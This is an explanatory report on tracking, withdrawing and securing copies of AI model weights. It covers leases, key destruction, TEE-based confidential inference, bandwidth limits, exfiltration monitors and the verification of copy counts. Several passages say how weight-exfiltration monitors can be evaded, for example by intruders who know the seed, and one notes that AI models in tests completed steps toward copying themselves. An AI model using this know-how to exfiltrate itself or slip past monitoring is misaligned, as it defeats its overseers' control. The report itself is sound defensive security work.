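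The main drawback is that an outage of the register can stop the whole service. When the register fails, each replica can run for another five to ten minutes, depending on when it last renewed its lease. If the renewals are evenly spread, 16 of the 40 replicas will have stopped after seven minutes, and all of them after about ten. A longer lease lets the service survive longer outages but makes revocation slower.

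| Length of lease | Latest stop after revocation | Longest outage with no effect | Outage that stops everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1 minute 5 seconds | 30 seconds | About 1 minute |
| 10 minutes | 10 minutes 5 seconds | 5 minutes | About 10 minutes |
| 1 day | 1 day 5 seconds | 12 hours | About 1 day |

Gray and Cheriton faced a different trade-off because they were concerned with how often workstations had to check with the server. They calculated that a 10-second lease cut this traffic to 10% of what it would be without leases. A register of 40 replicas with ten-minute leases receives only one renewal every 7.5 seconds, so traffic is not a problem. The choice of lease term therefore depends on how quickly the operator needs to revoke a copy and how reliable it can make the register.

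According to a later reader's review of *Leases*, the file server in the 1989 design was a single machine and so a single point of failure. An operator can run the register on five machines that decide by majority, so it survives the loss of any two. If the register loses its records in a crash, it can use Gray and Cheriton's remedy, which is to store only the longest term it ever granted and wait that long after restarting. With ten-minute leases and the clock error above, it would wait 10 minutes and 5 seconds before allowing replacements for copies it can't reach.

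The operator can also make a register outage less disruptive by having replicas stop answering when their leases end but keep their weights in memory for, say, another hour. They can resume as soon as the register is back, without reloading 400 gigabytes. This is acceptable if the lease is meant to limit how many replicas work at once. A copy the operator has deliberately revoked should unload its weights immediately.

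Leases only limit software that checks them. Gray and Cheriton claimed that leases give correct results when machines crash or lose contact, but they excluded machines that behave arbitrarily. A thief can remove the lease check from the serving program and run the stolen weights indefinitely. Within the operator's own service, leases are still very useful against faults and forgetfulness, which are probably more common causes of stray copies than theft.

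A stored file can't check a lease because it isn't running, but the operator can give it an expiry date and have a clean-up program delete it if nobody renews it. A researcher's copy might expire after 30 days, for example, while the master copy is exempt so that a missed reminder doesn't destroy the model. This removes forgotten copies, although they may survive in backups. RAND recommends a similar rule for people's access at SL3, where nobody has permanent access and permissions must be renewed periodically.

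### Withdrawing a model

Withdrawing a model takes several steps, and some of them have to happen in the right order. For the imaginary operator with its 143 sets of weights, they could be:

1. Set the quota and the desired number of replicas to zero, and switch off any system that loads weights ahead of demand, so that no software starts replacements.
2. Send new requests to another model, or refuse them. With 20 idle nodes and a replacement of the same size, the operator can have 20 new replicas ready before it stops the old ones. In an emergency it may have to accept an interruption.
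3. Stop the 40 replicas and wait until the count of terminating replicas is also zero. Then clear the weights that idle accelerators and sleeping engines still hold.
4. Delete the files in the three regional stores, including old versions, snapshots and backups, so that no cache can refill from them.
5. Purge the caches in main memory and on the 60 node disks.
6. Ask partner companies to do the same, and record their confirmations.
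7. Scan everything again and compare the result with the register.

The first two steps take effect within seconds or minutes and are enough for many problems. If a model gives bad medical advice, users are safe once it no longer answers them. The remaining steps matter when the concern is theft, or when someone inside the company might restart the model.

The last few copies usually take longest to delete. If one of the 60 nodes is away for repair, its disk still holds the weights when it comes back. The register should list that copy as "deletion requested" until the node confirms the deletion. A scan alone would miss the node while it is away. Backups can take much longer if the backup system doesn't allow early deletion.

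### Destroying the keys

Key destruction reaches files that the operator can't delete or has lost track of. It requires preparation, because the operator has to encrypt every stored copy from the start:

1. The operator creates a master key for the model and keeps it in a key management system, a service that uses keys on request but doesn't hand them out.
2. Each stored copy gets its own data key, which encrypts the weights.
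3. The master key encrypts the data keys, and the encrypted data key is saved next to the weights.
4. To load the model, a node asks the key management system to decrypt the data key, then uses it to decrypt the weights into memory.
5. To withdraw the model, the operator destroys the master key.

After the last step nobody can recover the data keys, so all the encrypted files become useless, including those in old backups and on the node that is away for repair. The European code and RAND's SL2 both specify encryption with at least 256 bits, which gives about 10⁷⁷ possible keys, too many for anyone to try.

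Destroying a key does not affect a running replica, whose weights are already decrypted in accelerator memory. Nor does it affect a decrypted file, such as one that a researcher saved for convenience or that serving software converted to a faster format. Under Appendix 4.2 of the European code, developers should prevent such files by decrypting weights only into non-persistent memory. If everyone follows this rule, the unencrypted weights disappear when the machines restart, and destroying the key makes the remaining encrypted copies unusable.

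Copies of the key are another weakness. A 256-bit key takes up only 32 bytes, so it is much easier to copy and hide than a 400-gigabyte model. Organisations also tend to keep spare keys in case of accidents. For SL5, RAND calls for an "irrecoverable key policy", with no alternative access and no system for retrieving lost keys. This makes key destruction reliable, but an administrator's mistake could then destroy a model that cost a great deal to train. Many cloud key services reduce this danger by waiting days or weeks before deleting a key. In the meantime, the operator can disable the key, which stops new loads at once and can be undone.

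How the operator assigns keys also determines which models it can withdraw separately. If the original model and its derivatives share a master key, destroying that key makes all of them unusable. If each model has its own key, the operator can withdraw one derivative and keep the others. To do this, it has to know which keys belong to the affected models, so the register entry includes the key.

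### Withdrawn models that still exist

Developers often stop offering a model without deleting it. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering, and within days the company returned users to an earlier version. It could do this only because it still had that version's weights. Any operator that wants to be able to undo a bad update has to keep at least one previous version ready to load, which is a good reason not to destroy keys as soon as it replaces a model.

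In November 2025, Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. A retired Claude model may therefore have no replicas or users but still have at least one stored copy. Since Anthropic has signed the European code, that copy remains subject to the code's security commitment until a more capable open-weight model makes it exempt.

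An operator could delete all but two of the 143 sets of weights, encrypt the remaining two, and store them offline in different places under the control of different people. This removes most of the opportunities for theft and stops the model from working, but the operator can still bring it back for research or if its replacement fails. For a model that is dangerous in itself, full deletion is safer, but the operator then loses the chance to study what went wrong. When a company announces that it has "withdrawn" or "retired" a model, readers can't tell which of these it has done.

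### What the law can demand

Under *Article 93* of the EU AI Act (European Commission, text as of July 2026), the Commission may request that a provider of a general-purpose model restrict its availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it, where this is "necessary and appropriate". Another article lets the Commission fine providers that don't comply. Before the Commission makes a request, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce the risk in some other way, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the matter.

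The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, the products built on models. Withdrawing a system means preventing its further supply, while recalling it means retrieving it from the organisations that use it or disabling it there. If the same meanings apply to models, a provider could comply with a request to withdraw by ending sales in the EU, without deleting any weights. A recall would have to reach copies at partner companies, so the provider would need to know where they are. A recall could hardly succeed for weights that the public has downloaded, because the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that an open-weight release cannot be revoked.

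California's legislature passed a broader rule, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. This meant stopping the training of a model and the operation of all copies and derivatives under the developer's control, which excluded stolen copies. To comply, a developer would have needed to know where its replicas and derivatives were running and which model each derivative came from. Tracking stored files would have mattered less, because a file that nobody runs is already shut down.

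Neither Article 93 nor the European code requires a provider to report how many copies it has. The code's register of devices and locations comes closest, but the code is voluntary and the register is internal. A provider that received a recall request would still have a practical reason to count, because it would have to account for every copy it had made or handed out to show that it had complied.

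## How can encryption and network limits prevent unauthorised copies?

An intruder who controls a machine can bypass a quota or a lease, but encryption and network limits are harder to bypass. The operator can encrypt the weights so that only a machine running approved software can decrypt them, and it can limit how fast data can leave the data centre, so that a large file takes weeks to get out. Encryption can also give the operator an upper bound on how many copies it has loaded, without relying on the control plane's records.

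### Weights that only approved software can read

Encrypting the stored files does not protect the weights on a running node, where an administrator or an intruder can copy them from memory. Confidential inference deals with this by decrypting the weights only inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated part of a machine whose memory even the operating system can't read. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), written by a security company and an AI developer, describes a design in which a key service releases the decryption key only to a machine that has shown what software it is running. The evidence is an attestation, a statement signed by the hardware. For the imaginary 400-gigabyte model, a load would go like this:

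1. The operator has already encrypted the stored weights with a data key and a master key, as it would to prepare for key destruction. The key service holds the master key.
2. A node starts a loading program inside its TEE. The program works for any model and contains no secrets, so anyone may inspect it.
3. The hardware computes hashes of the program, the operating system under it and the start-up process. These hashes are the program's measurements.
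4. The program creates a temporary pair of keys. The public key can only encrypt, and the private key, which decrypts, never leaves the TEE.
5. The hardware signs a document containing the measurements and the public key. The program sends it to the key service together with the encrypted data key.
6. The key service checks the signature and compares the measurements with its list of approved programs. If they match, it decrypts the data key, encrypts it again with the temporary public key and sends it back.
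7. The program recovers the data key, decrypts the weights and loads them onto the accelerators.

Someone who intercepts the reply in step 6 can't use it, because only the private key inside that TEE can decrypt it. If an intruder alters the program so that it also writes the weights to disk, its hash changes and the key service refuses the request.

The last step is complicated because accelerators are separate chips from the processor that runs the program. Some, such as Nvidia's H100, have their own TEE, so the weights can travel between the two chips encrypted. If an accelerator has none, the operator can reserve it for the processor's TEE, but the weights then cross the connection unencrypted, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic call "not airtight". Their design also doesn't cover the links between accelerators. This matters little for the weights in ordinary serving, because each shard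 stays on its accelerator and only intermediate results cross those links.

This encryption should slow the system mostly during loading, when 400 gigabytes have to pass from the processor to the accelerators once. Each later token adds very little traffic. If encryption cut the speed of that path to a tenth, loading from main memory would take 8 seconds instead of 0.8. The operator also cannot cache decrypted weights in ordinary main memory, because that would defeat the purpose of encrypting them. Caches have to hold encrypted files, and the weights have to be decrypted again at every start.

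The operator must also decide where to run the key service. A cloud provider's own service is easiest, but an intruder who takes over the operator's administrator account could edit the rules to gain access, and the provider could bypass the rules. If the operator runs the service on its own machine, it has to build it securely and check attestations correctly, which is difficult. The third option is to run the key service inside a TEE as well, so that the master key never exists outside one. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that RAND's two highest security levels effectively require this, although it is awkward to build in a TEE without permanent storage.

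### Counting copies from the key log

Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every use of the key service to decrypt weights, so that the operator can trace misuse. The same log can also put a limit on the number of loaded copies:

loaded copies ≤ keys released − sessions known to have ended

A session is one run of the loading program in one TEE, from the release of the key until the program stops. If the log shows 600 releases in a month and the operator has confirmed the end of 555 sessions, at most 45 copies are loaded. If the control plane shows only 40, the other five could be failed loads or replicas on nodes that have lost their connection, and the log shows which machines to check.

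This has an advantage over scanning, which can only cover machines the operator knows about. A forgotten machine also has to ask for a key, so it appears in the log. The key service can enforce a quota too, by refusing a key while 40 sessions are open. Leases become much stronger as well. The lease check is part of the measured program, so an intruder who removes it no longer gets a key. (The TEE needs a trustworthy clock for this, or the intruder could make a ten-minute lease last all year.)

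The formula holds only if three conditions are met:

- no unencrypted weights exist outside the TEEs;
- the approved program can't pass on the weights or the data key;
- each release of a key serves a single session.

Unencrypted weights usually exist elsewhere, at least for a while, because developers normally train models outside TEEs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest either destroying the unencrypted originals as soon as the encrypted version is ready or training inside a TEE too. The operator in the earlier example had 103 stored sets of weights, and any unencrypted set could be used to start a replica without a key, as could unencrypted late checkpoints and copies that researchers keep. Having no unencrypted copies elsewhere is probably the hardest condition for a developer with busy research teams to meet, and the log does not show when it is broken.

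An approved program can leak weights even if nobody has tampered with it. The primer *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) explains that attestation proves which code a machine has loaded, not that the code is correct. The loading program depends on a lot of third-party software, such as the Linux kernel and PyTorch, and a bug in any of it could expose the weights. An intruder could also attack the computer that compiles the program and insert hidden functions before anyone measures it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend a reproducible build, in which two parties compile the published source separately and check that they get identical files. The operator also has to keep its list of approved programs up to date. If it retires a version because of a security flaw but the key service still accepts that version's measurements, an intruder can start the old program and exploit the flaw.

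Some fast-loading systems deliberately break the last condition. λScale has running nodes send their weights to new ones, so a single key release could lead to 40 loaded copies. To keep both the speed and the count, an operator would have to make every receiving node obtain its own key. A program that saved the data key for use after a restart would also cause an undercount. An overcount still gives a valid ceiling on the number of copies. For example, if each of the 18 nodes in one of DeepSeek's decoding units needed its own key, the log would show 18 releases for one loaded copy.

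A forged attestation is worse than any of these failures. An attacker with the hardware's signing key could make an ordinary computer look like an approved TEE. The log would show one release, but the attacker could copy the unencrypted weights as often as they liked.

### Attacks on trusted hardware

In 2025 researchers published three physical attacks on TEEs in server processors, called WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. In each, the attacker installs a device between the processor and the main memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces Battering RAM and TEE.fail to the way current TEEs encrypt memory. As long as the key doesn't change, the same data in the same place always gives the same encrypted result, which leaks information. Fixing this would require changing the processor's hardware.

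WireTap and Battering RAM worked only with an older type of memory. SecurityWeek, a trade news site, reports that TEE.fail also works with the current type, so it works against the newest TEEs from both Intel and AMD. The attack affects Nvidia's accelerators indirectly, because their attestation relies on a TEE in the main processor.

Neither processor maker treated this as a fault it had to fix. Intel repeats in its security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) that its product is not designed to resist physical attacks of this type. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no countermeasures. When the attack became public that October, The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used it outside research. The researchers recommended software countermeasures, which are likely to be expensive.

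How much this matters depends on who has access to the machine. *TEE Anchor* points out that machines in a well-guarded data centre are better protected, because the attacker has to open the server and install the device. There the attack would probably need a dishonest technician. Protection is much weaker when the model runs on a customer's or partner's own premises, because the people with access to the server are the ones the TEE should keep out. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list such deployments among the main uses of confidential inference. They also note that RAND's top two levels call for TEEs with protection against physical attacks, which Intel and AMD expressly don't promise.

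Guards don't help against an attack that needs no physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers extracted a root secret from Milan, an older generation of AMD server chips, using software alone. An operator can respond by having its key service refuse chips of that generation, but only after someone has published the weakness.

### Slowing the weights down

An intruder who has got hold of unencrypted weights on a machine still has to move them out of the data centre. The intruder need not be a person, since in controlled tests AI models have completed many of the steps they would need to copy themselves to other machines. Whoever is behind the attempt, the size of the weights works in the operator's favour. With a limit on outgoing data, the time needed is

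days = size of the weights / (compression × daily limit)

At 10 gigabytes a day, an intruder needs 100 days to copy out 1 terabyte of weights. If the intruder first compresses the weights fourfold, for example by quantising them from 16 bits to four, it takes 25 days.

Such a limit is practical because text takes up little data. A token is about four bytes of English text, so even if the imaginary operator served its peak of 50,000 tokens a second all day, its replies would total only 17 gigabytes. A limit just above that wouldn't affect customers, but an intruder would need about 23 days to send out the 400-gigabyte model, even using the whole allowance. Without a limit, it could take minutes. This kind of limit is much less effective for a service that sends out images or video, because its normal traffic is much larger.

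The limit has to apply to the data centre as a whole. If each of the 40 nodes had its own allowance of 10 gigabytes a day, an intruder who controlled all of them could move the entire model in one day. The operator also needs exceptions, because sending the model to a new region means letting 400 gigabytes out at full speed. More than one person should have to approve each exception, because an exception that one person can grant is an obvious target.

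Anthropic introduced limits of this kind in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its "AI Safety Level 3" safeguards. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) presents the safeguards as a precaution, since the company hadn't established whether the model needed them. The security measures are meant to protect the weights from capable non-state attackers. Anthropic described more than 100 security controls, including "preliminary" bandwidth controls and a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights. Security systems can block unusual traffic that suggests someone is taking weights out. The company expected the limits to become low enough over time that even an intruder who had broken into much of the system would find it very difficult to take the weights out before being detected.

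The announcement gives no figure for the limit, so outsiders can't work out how many days it would delay unauthorised copying. Anthropic also reported that, to set limits, its staff had to find out what data was leaving its internal systems and why, which improved their ability to detect and respond to attacks. An operator could use the same information to find out where its weights have gone.

### Checking replies against a trusted rerun

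A bandwidth limit can't be lower than the traffic customers need, so an intruder might try to hide pieces of the weights in ordinary replies. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) propose a way to make this very slow. A reply is almost completely determined by the model, the prompt and a random seed, the number the software uses to generate its random choices between possible tokens. If the operator records the seed, a second server that the intruder doesn't control can repeat the calculation and check whether the reply is what the model should have produced.

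The rerun doesn't match perfectly even when everyone is honest. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding them in a different order can give a slightly different result, and the order can change with the number of requests in a batch. Occasionally this changes which token is chosen. In the paper's experiments, this could happen at about 2% of positions. The trusted server therefore calculates how likely a correctly run machine with the same seed would be to produce each token, allowing for small errors, and flags tokens that are too unlikely.

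The defender can then work out how much hidden information could pass the check. If the check would accept N different replies to a prompt, a reply can carry at most log₂ N bits. For example, if ten positions in a 500-token reply each have two acceptable tokens and the others have only one, there are 2¹⁰ acceptable replies, so the limit is 10 bits. Without any check, each token could carry about 16 bits, or 8,000 in total, so the check reduces the reply's capacity to about 0.1% of what it would otherwise be.

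Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four open-weight models, with 500 prompts and replies of up to 500 tokens. For the largest, a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, less than 0.5% of the traffic remained usable for carrying data, which slows an intruder down by a factor of more than 200. Combined with a bandwidth limit, the delay becomes very long:

| Outgoing data per day | Usable share | Time for 1 TB | Time if compressed fourfold |
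|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 GB | All | 1 day | 6 hours |
| 1,000 GB | 0.5% | 200 days | 50 days |
| 10 GB | All | 100 days | 25 days |
| 10 GB | 0.5% | 55 years | 14 years |

The paper's abstract gives the false-positive rate for this result as "< 10⁻²", which is 1%, but its list of contributions gives "10⁻² %", or 0.01%. The lower figure is more likely to be right, because the charts show the rate as a percentage of tokens and the abstract has probably lost its percent sign. If false alarms were independent, 5% of 500-token replies would contain at least one at the lower rate, and 99% would at the higher rate. Even at the lower rate, the imaginary operator would have about five flagged tokens every second at peak. Rinberg and colleagues leave it to each operator to decide how to combine flagged tokens and when to raise an alarm.

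The check takes fairly little compute. The trusted server already has the complete reply, so it can process all the tokens in one pass instead of writing them one at a time, and it needs to check only a random sample of messages. If 1% of messages carried hidden data, a sample of 460 would have a 99% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 12,460 would have the same chance of including at least 100. The server needs its own copy of the weights, so an operator with 40 loaded copies would then have 41. Rinberg and colleagues advise restricting what the new server can send out.

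The protection works only if the trusted server is out of the intruder's reach, the log of prompts, replies and seeds is complete, and the intruder can neither choose the seeds nor predict which messages the operator will check. The method covers only the text of replies, not a stolen backup, a developer's laptop or signals hidden in the timing of replies. It can also find ordinary faults, because it flags any reply that the model shouldn't have given. It might have caught the bug that put stray Thai and Chinese characters into Claude's answers in 2025.

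### Detection that runs continuously

A monitor that raises the alarm at the first bad token will sooner or later raise it on honest traffic. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, published in October, set out to limit the chance of any false alarm, however long the monitor runs. Their method looks at whole replies. It keeps a running score that starts at 1, and after each reply it multiplies the score by

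1 + λ × (A − q)

where A is 1 if the reply deviates from the trusted rerun by more than a set amount and 0 if it doesn't, q is a cautious estimate of how often honest replies do this, and λ sets the size of the step.

Suppose 10% of honest replies deviate and λ is 20/9. A deviating reply then triples the score, and any other reply multiplies it by 7/9. On honest traffic the average factor is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 7/9 = 1, so the score doesn't grow on average. If 30% of replies deviate, it grows by about 17% per reply and reaches the alarm level of 200 after about 35 replies. The real monitor averages seven such scores, each with a different threshold for what counts as a deviation, and adjusts λ as it goes, using only earlier replies. A score that doesn't grow on average has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching 200. Adding 0.5% for the chance that q is too low, the chance of ever raising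 a false alarm is at most 1%.

This guarantee holds only if future traffic resembles the honest traffic from which the operator estimated q. New hardware, new serving software or a different mix of prompts can require a new estimate. The operator must also be sure that nobody had compromised the servers when it collected the original traffic.

The researchers tested the monitor on four open-weight models, drawing 1,000 streams of 250 replies for each test. The monitor never flagged an honest stream. When the simulated intruder didn't know the random seed, the monitor caught all of the intruder's streams, typically within 6 to 14 replies. Intruders who knew the seed were harder to catch, because they could make their deviations look more like ordinary rounding errors. The monitor caught all the streams from a 32-billion-parameter model at 0.026 bits per token, but none from a 30-billion-parameter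 model at 0.030. The second model's honest replies differ from the rerun more often, which makes an intruder's deviations harder to detect.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also tested the earlier token classification with the simplest alarm, which goes off at the first token in the most serious class. It went off on at least 98% of honest streams for every model and missed all the intruders who didn't know the seed. Rinberg and colleagues hadn't recommended that alarm rule, so the result mainly shows that a per-token check must combine evidence carefully, and it doesn't contradict their calculation of how much data can get through.

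The new results are also limited because all 1,000 streams in a test reused the same 250 replies and the servers handled one request at a time. Batching on a busy service would probably cause more honest deviations. Both papers have a co-author at Anthropic, but neither reports a test on Claude.

The leaks that the monitor missed were too slow to be a practical way to steal a model. If every reply from the imaginary operator leaked 0.03 bits per token, 50,000 tokens a second would leak 16 megabytes a day. At that rate, stealing the 400-gigabyte model would take 68 years, or 17 years after fourfold compression.

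A bandwidth limit does little to protect small secrets, as Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues warn, and the key that decrypts the weights is only 32 bytes. Pattern Labs and Anthropic allow the encrypted files to be kept in less secure storage because the files are useless without the key, but a thief could take them now and wait for the key to leak. Encrypted files are as large as the originals, so a bandwidth limit slows their theft just as much. An operator that uses both encryption and a bandwidth limit should therefore keep the encrypted files behind the limit too.

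## Can an outsider verify how many copies exist?

The operator in the last two sections wanted an accurate count and controlled the machines running the copies. A regulator, or a government that has signed an AI agreement with a rival, may not control the machines, and whoever does may not want an accurate count. If a company claims to hold exactly 40 copies of a model, it can use cryptography to prove that it has at least 40, but no exchange of ordinary messages can prove that it has at most 40. Proving an upper limit always requires further assumptions about the hardware, and the proposals for AI agreements differ mainly in which assumptions they make.

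### Proving a minimum

Methods for proving that at least a given number of copies exist come from paid file storage. *Dynamic proofs of retrievability with low server storage* (2020) describes a client who pays for three copies of a file to guard against data loss. A dishonest provider could keep one copy and use it to answer every question about the other two. Benet, Dalrymple and Greco (2017) proposed a way to catch such a provider in *Proof of Replication*. Filecoin, a network whose members earn money by storing other people's files, now uses proofs of this type.

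The trick is to make the copies different from one another. Fisch, Bonneau and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling Proof-of-Replication for Filecoin Mining*, describe a basic version:

1. The provider splits the file into blocks and mixes each block with a hash of the copy's own identity number and the block's position.
2. It puts each mixed block through an encoding that is slow to compute but quick to reverse. The encoded blocks form one replica. (In this field a replica is a stored file, not a serving unit.)
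3. At regular intervals, the verifier asks for a few randomly chosen blocks of each replica and sets a time limit.
4. The verifier reverses the encoding, removes the identity number and checks that the result matches the original file.

Suppose encoding a block takes ten minutes and the verifier asks for blocks every five minutes. A provider that has kept only the first replica can't produce blocks of the second in time, so it fails. If a provider has thrown away 5% of a replica, it has a 36% chance of passing a check of 20 blocks, but only about a 1 in 28,500 chance of passing ten such checks in a row.

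The slow encoding makes this basic version impractical for large files. Fisch and colleagues estimate that a one-gigabyte file would take more than 13 days on a machine with limited parallelism. At that rate, the imaginary 400-gigabyte model would take over 14 years. They therefore present faster designs that encode the file as a chain, with each block depending on several earlier ones. In *A Complexity-Theoretic Approach to Proofs of Space* (2026), the verifier still accepts an answer only if it arrives within a set time.

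Filecoin calls the encoding step sealing. According to Filecoin's *Proof-of-Replication (PoRep)*, the result depends on the data, the member who seals it and the time, so a member who seals the same file again later gets a different proof. *FileInsurer* (2022) explains that for as long as members then store the replica, they must keep proving that they still have it.

Fisch (2018) writes in *PoReps* that proofs of replication "fundamentally cannot guarantee that the data is stored redundantly". A provider could encrypt all three replicas with a single short key, store the key next to them and decrypt whatever the verifier asks for. It would pass every check, but losing the key would destroy all three replicas. The proof shows only that the provider has set aside enough space for three replicas, which may all be on the same drive. The argument that they are three usable copies is economic,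 since a provider gains nothing by scrambling them.

A proven minimum number of copies has a modest use for AI models, since a company that has promised to preserve a retired model could periodically prove that it still has the weights. However, most people who worry about copies want a proven maximum. A developer under a limit gains by having more copies than it claims, unlike a storage provider, which gains by having fewer.

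An outsider with access only to a model's API, the interface through which customers' programs send requests, can learn very little about how many copies exist. Testers may be able to tell which model is responding by comparing its answers with those of a known model. This check is useful because *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern models in use, lists lying about which model is running among the ways a company could cheat. But one loaded copy gives the same answers as 40, so a successful test proves only that at least one copy exists. Testers can raise that minimum by measuring output. If a group of them together received 60,000 tokens a second, and one replica of the imaginary model can't produce more than 6,000, at least ten replicas must be running. The test couldn't rule out additional running replicas or other copies of the model's files stored on a disk.

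### Why messages can't prove a maximum

A verifier can't detect an unused copy of a model by questioning the company that holds it. Suppose two companies have identical computers and one copy of a model each, but the second also has a spare copy on an unplugged disk. Copying a file leaves the original unchanged, and the spare plays no part in the answers, so the second company can answer any question exactly as the first would, and just as fast. The verifier receives the same messages from both, so it must accept both or reject both.

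A maximum becomes possible if the verifier knows how much room there is for copies. It can then ask for proof that something else fills part of that room, and subtract:

copies ≤ (total capacity − capacity proven to hold something else) / size of one copy

A company can prove that at least a certain amount of its capacity is filled with other data, much as storage providers prove that they hold the data they are paid to store. Subtracting that minimum from the company's total capacity gives a maximum for the space the weights could occupy. The difficulty is in establishing the total, because the verifier has to know it and be sure that the company has no other capacity.

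Data held in quantum states are an exception. Nobody can copy an unknown quantum state perfectly, and some schemes let a holder prove that it has destroyed its only chance of reading a message. Model weights are ordinary bits, so these schemes don't apply to them.

### Proving that a small device is empty

The subtraction works best on a small device with a fixed memory. Perito and Tsudik (2010), in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure*, wanted to be certain that no malicious program remained on a wireless sensor, without opening it or adding special hardware. Their protocol fills the whole memory with random data:

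1. The verifier sends enough random bits to fill all the writable memory.
2. The device stores them, overwriting everything that was there.
3. The device computes a short authentication code from the stored bits, using the last 128 or more bits as the key, and sends back the code.
4. The verifier knows the same bits, so it computes the code too and compares.

The key comes last so that the device has to store all the random data before it can start computing the authentication code. If it only had to return an ordinary hash, it could update the hash as the bits came in and discard them, leaving the malicious program where it was. Nor can it make room for the program by compressing the data, which is random. If a device with 1,000 bytes of memory keeps a 100-byte program, it has room for only 900 of the random bytes, and its chance of guessing the missing 100 bytes (800 bits) is 1 in 2⁸⁰⁰.

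Perito and Tsudik tried this on a MicaZ sensor with 644 kilobytes of memory. Sending the random data took about 59 seconds, and the fastest of three authentication codes took another 28.3. To save time, the device can compute the code over a random sample of blocks. In their example the memory has 5,120 blocks, the device has failed to store 1% of them, and the verifier checks 512. The chance of catching the device is 1 − 0.99⁵¹², or 99.4%. (The paper gives 99.94%, probably a slip.)

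Sampling would work even better for model weights because they are large. Someone keeping a quantised 100-gigabyte version in a node's 640 gigabytes of accelerator memory would have to leave about 16% of the blocks unwritten. A check of 50 random blocks would miss this about once in 5,000 attempts. Filling the accelerator memory at 10 gigabits a second would take under nine minutes, but a server with 64 terabytes of disk would need another 14 hours.

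The assumptions are much harder to meet in a data centre than on a sensor. Perito and Tsudik require that nobody has changed the hardware, that a small part of the memory is read-only, and that the device communicates only with the verifier during the test. A node with a network connection could send the random data to another machine, which would compute the code for it. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) shows that complete isolation isn't necessary if communication with such a helper is slow enough. The verifier asks a series of quick questions, and a device that had to consult a distant helper would answer too late.

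Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*, tested this protection on three small devices about a metre from the verifier. With 71 quick questions, the verifier could be 99.9% sure that a device had erased at least 90% of the memory under test. Using the fastest hash function for each, the three protocols took between 6.8 and 31.1 seconds for 2 to 8 kilobytes. Guaranteeing that 99% of the memory had been erased would take hundreds of questions.

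A guarantee of 90% erasure might be enough for a single node, since the remaining 64 gigabytes couldn't hold even the quantised model. But over 40 nodes the remainders total 2,560 gigabytes, enough for six full copies split into shards. An erasure proof also covers only one device at one moment. The company could move the weights elsewhere before the test and bring them back afterwards, unless the inspectors erased every device that might hold them while no data could move between devices.

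### A ceiling from the hardware

Inspectors who can't empty the machines can still count them. A complete loaded copy has to fit in accelerator memory, so

loaded copies ≤ number of accelerators × memory of each / size of the weights

At most 800 copies of a one-terabyte model fit on 10,000 accelerators with 80 gigabytes of memory each (10,000 × 80 / 1,000 = 800). In practice fewer would fit, because KV caches also take up memory and copies may not be able to share hardware. If each copy needs its own accelerators, it takes 13 of them, which allows 769 copies. If each copy needs its own two nodes of eight accelerators, only 625 fit. Quantising the model to a quarter of its size raises the maximum to 3,200, so an agreement that uses such a limit has to specify the smallest version that counts as a copy.

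The ceiling doesn't apply to stored copies. Forty ordinary drives of 20 terabytes could hold another 800 sets of the files, and people can buy drives without attracting attention. Accelerators are easier to track because few companies make them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Governments could start immediately if they let each other's inspectors in. Future chips could instead prove their approximate location remotely by answering servers in known places so quickly that they can't be far away. This fails if someone extracts a chip's private key, because another machine could then answer in its place.

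Outsiders have to work from estimates when a company hasn't let inspectors in. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes these for the leading developers. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's computing capacity at the end of 2025 at about 1,743,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval from 1,251,000 to 2,185,000. If these were all H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each, they could hold at most about 139,000 copies of a one-terabyte model. The ends of the confidence interval give maximums of about 100,000 and 175,000.

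That calculation misuses the H100-equivalent, which measures speed, not memory. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) defines the unit as a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations divided by the H100's, so Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 however much memory it has. Nvidia's H200 is as fast as the H100 but has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a fleet of H200s with the same number of H100-equivalents could hold 246,000 copies. Developers rarely disclose which chips they have, and Epoch AI often has to infer capacity from electrical power or spending, so outsiders can't correct precisely for differences in memory.

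Even with the right memory figures, the result would be a rough ceiling on how many copies OpenAI could load, probably far above the number it does load, because the same chips also train models, run experiments and serve other models. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI used about half of its computing in 2025 for research and development and the other half to serve users. The ceiling should still include the research half, because a chip that runs experiments today can load the public model tomorrow. The estimate may also leave out copies that a cloud partner runs on its own account.

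### Looking at what the chips hold

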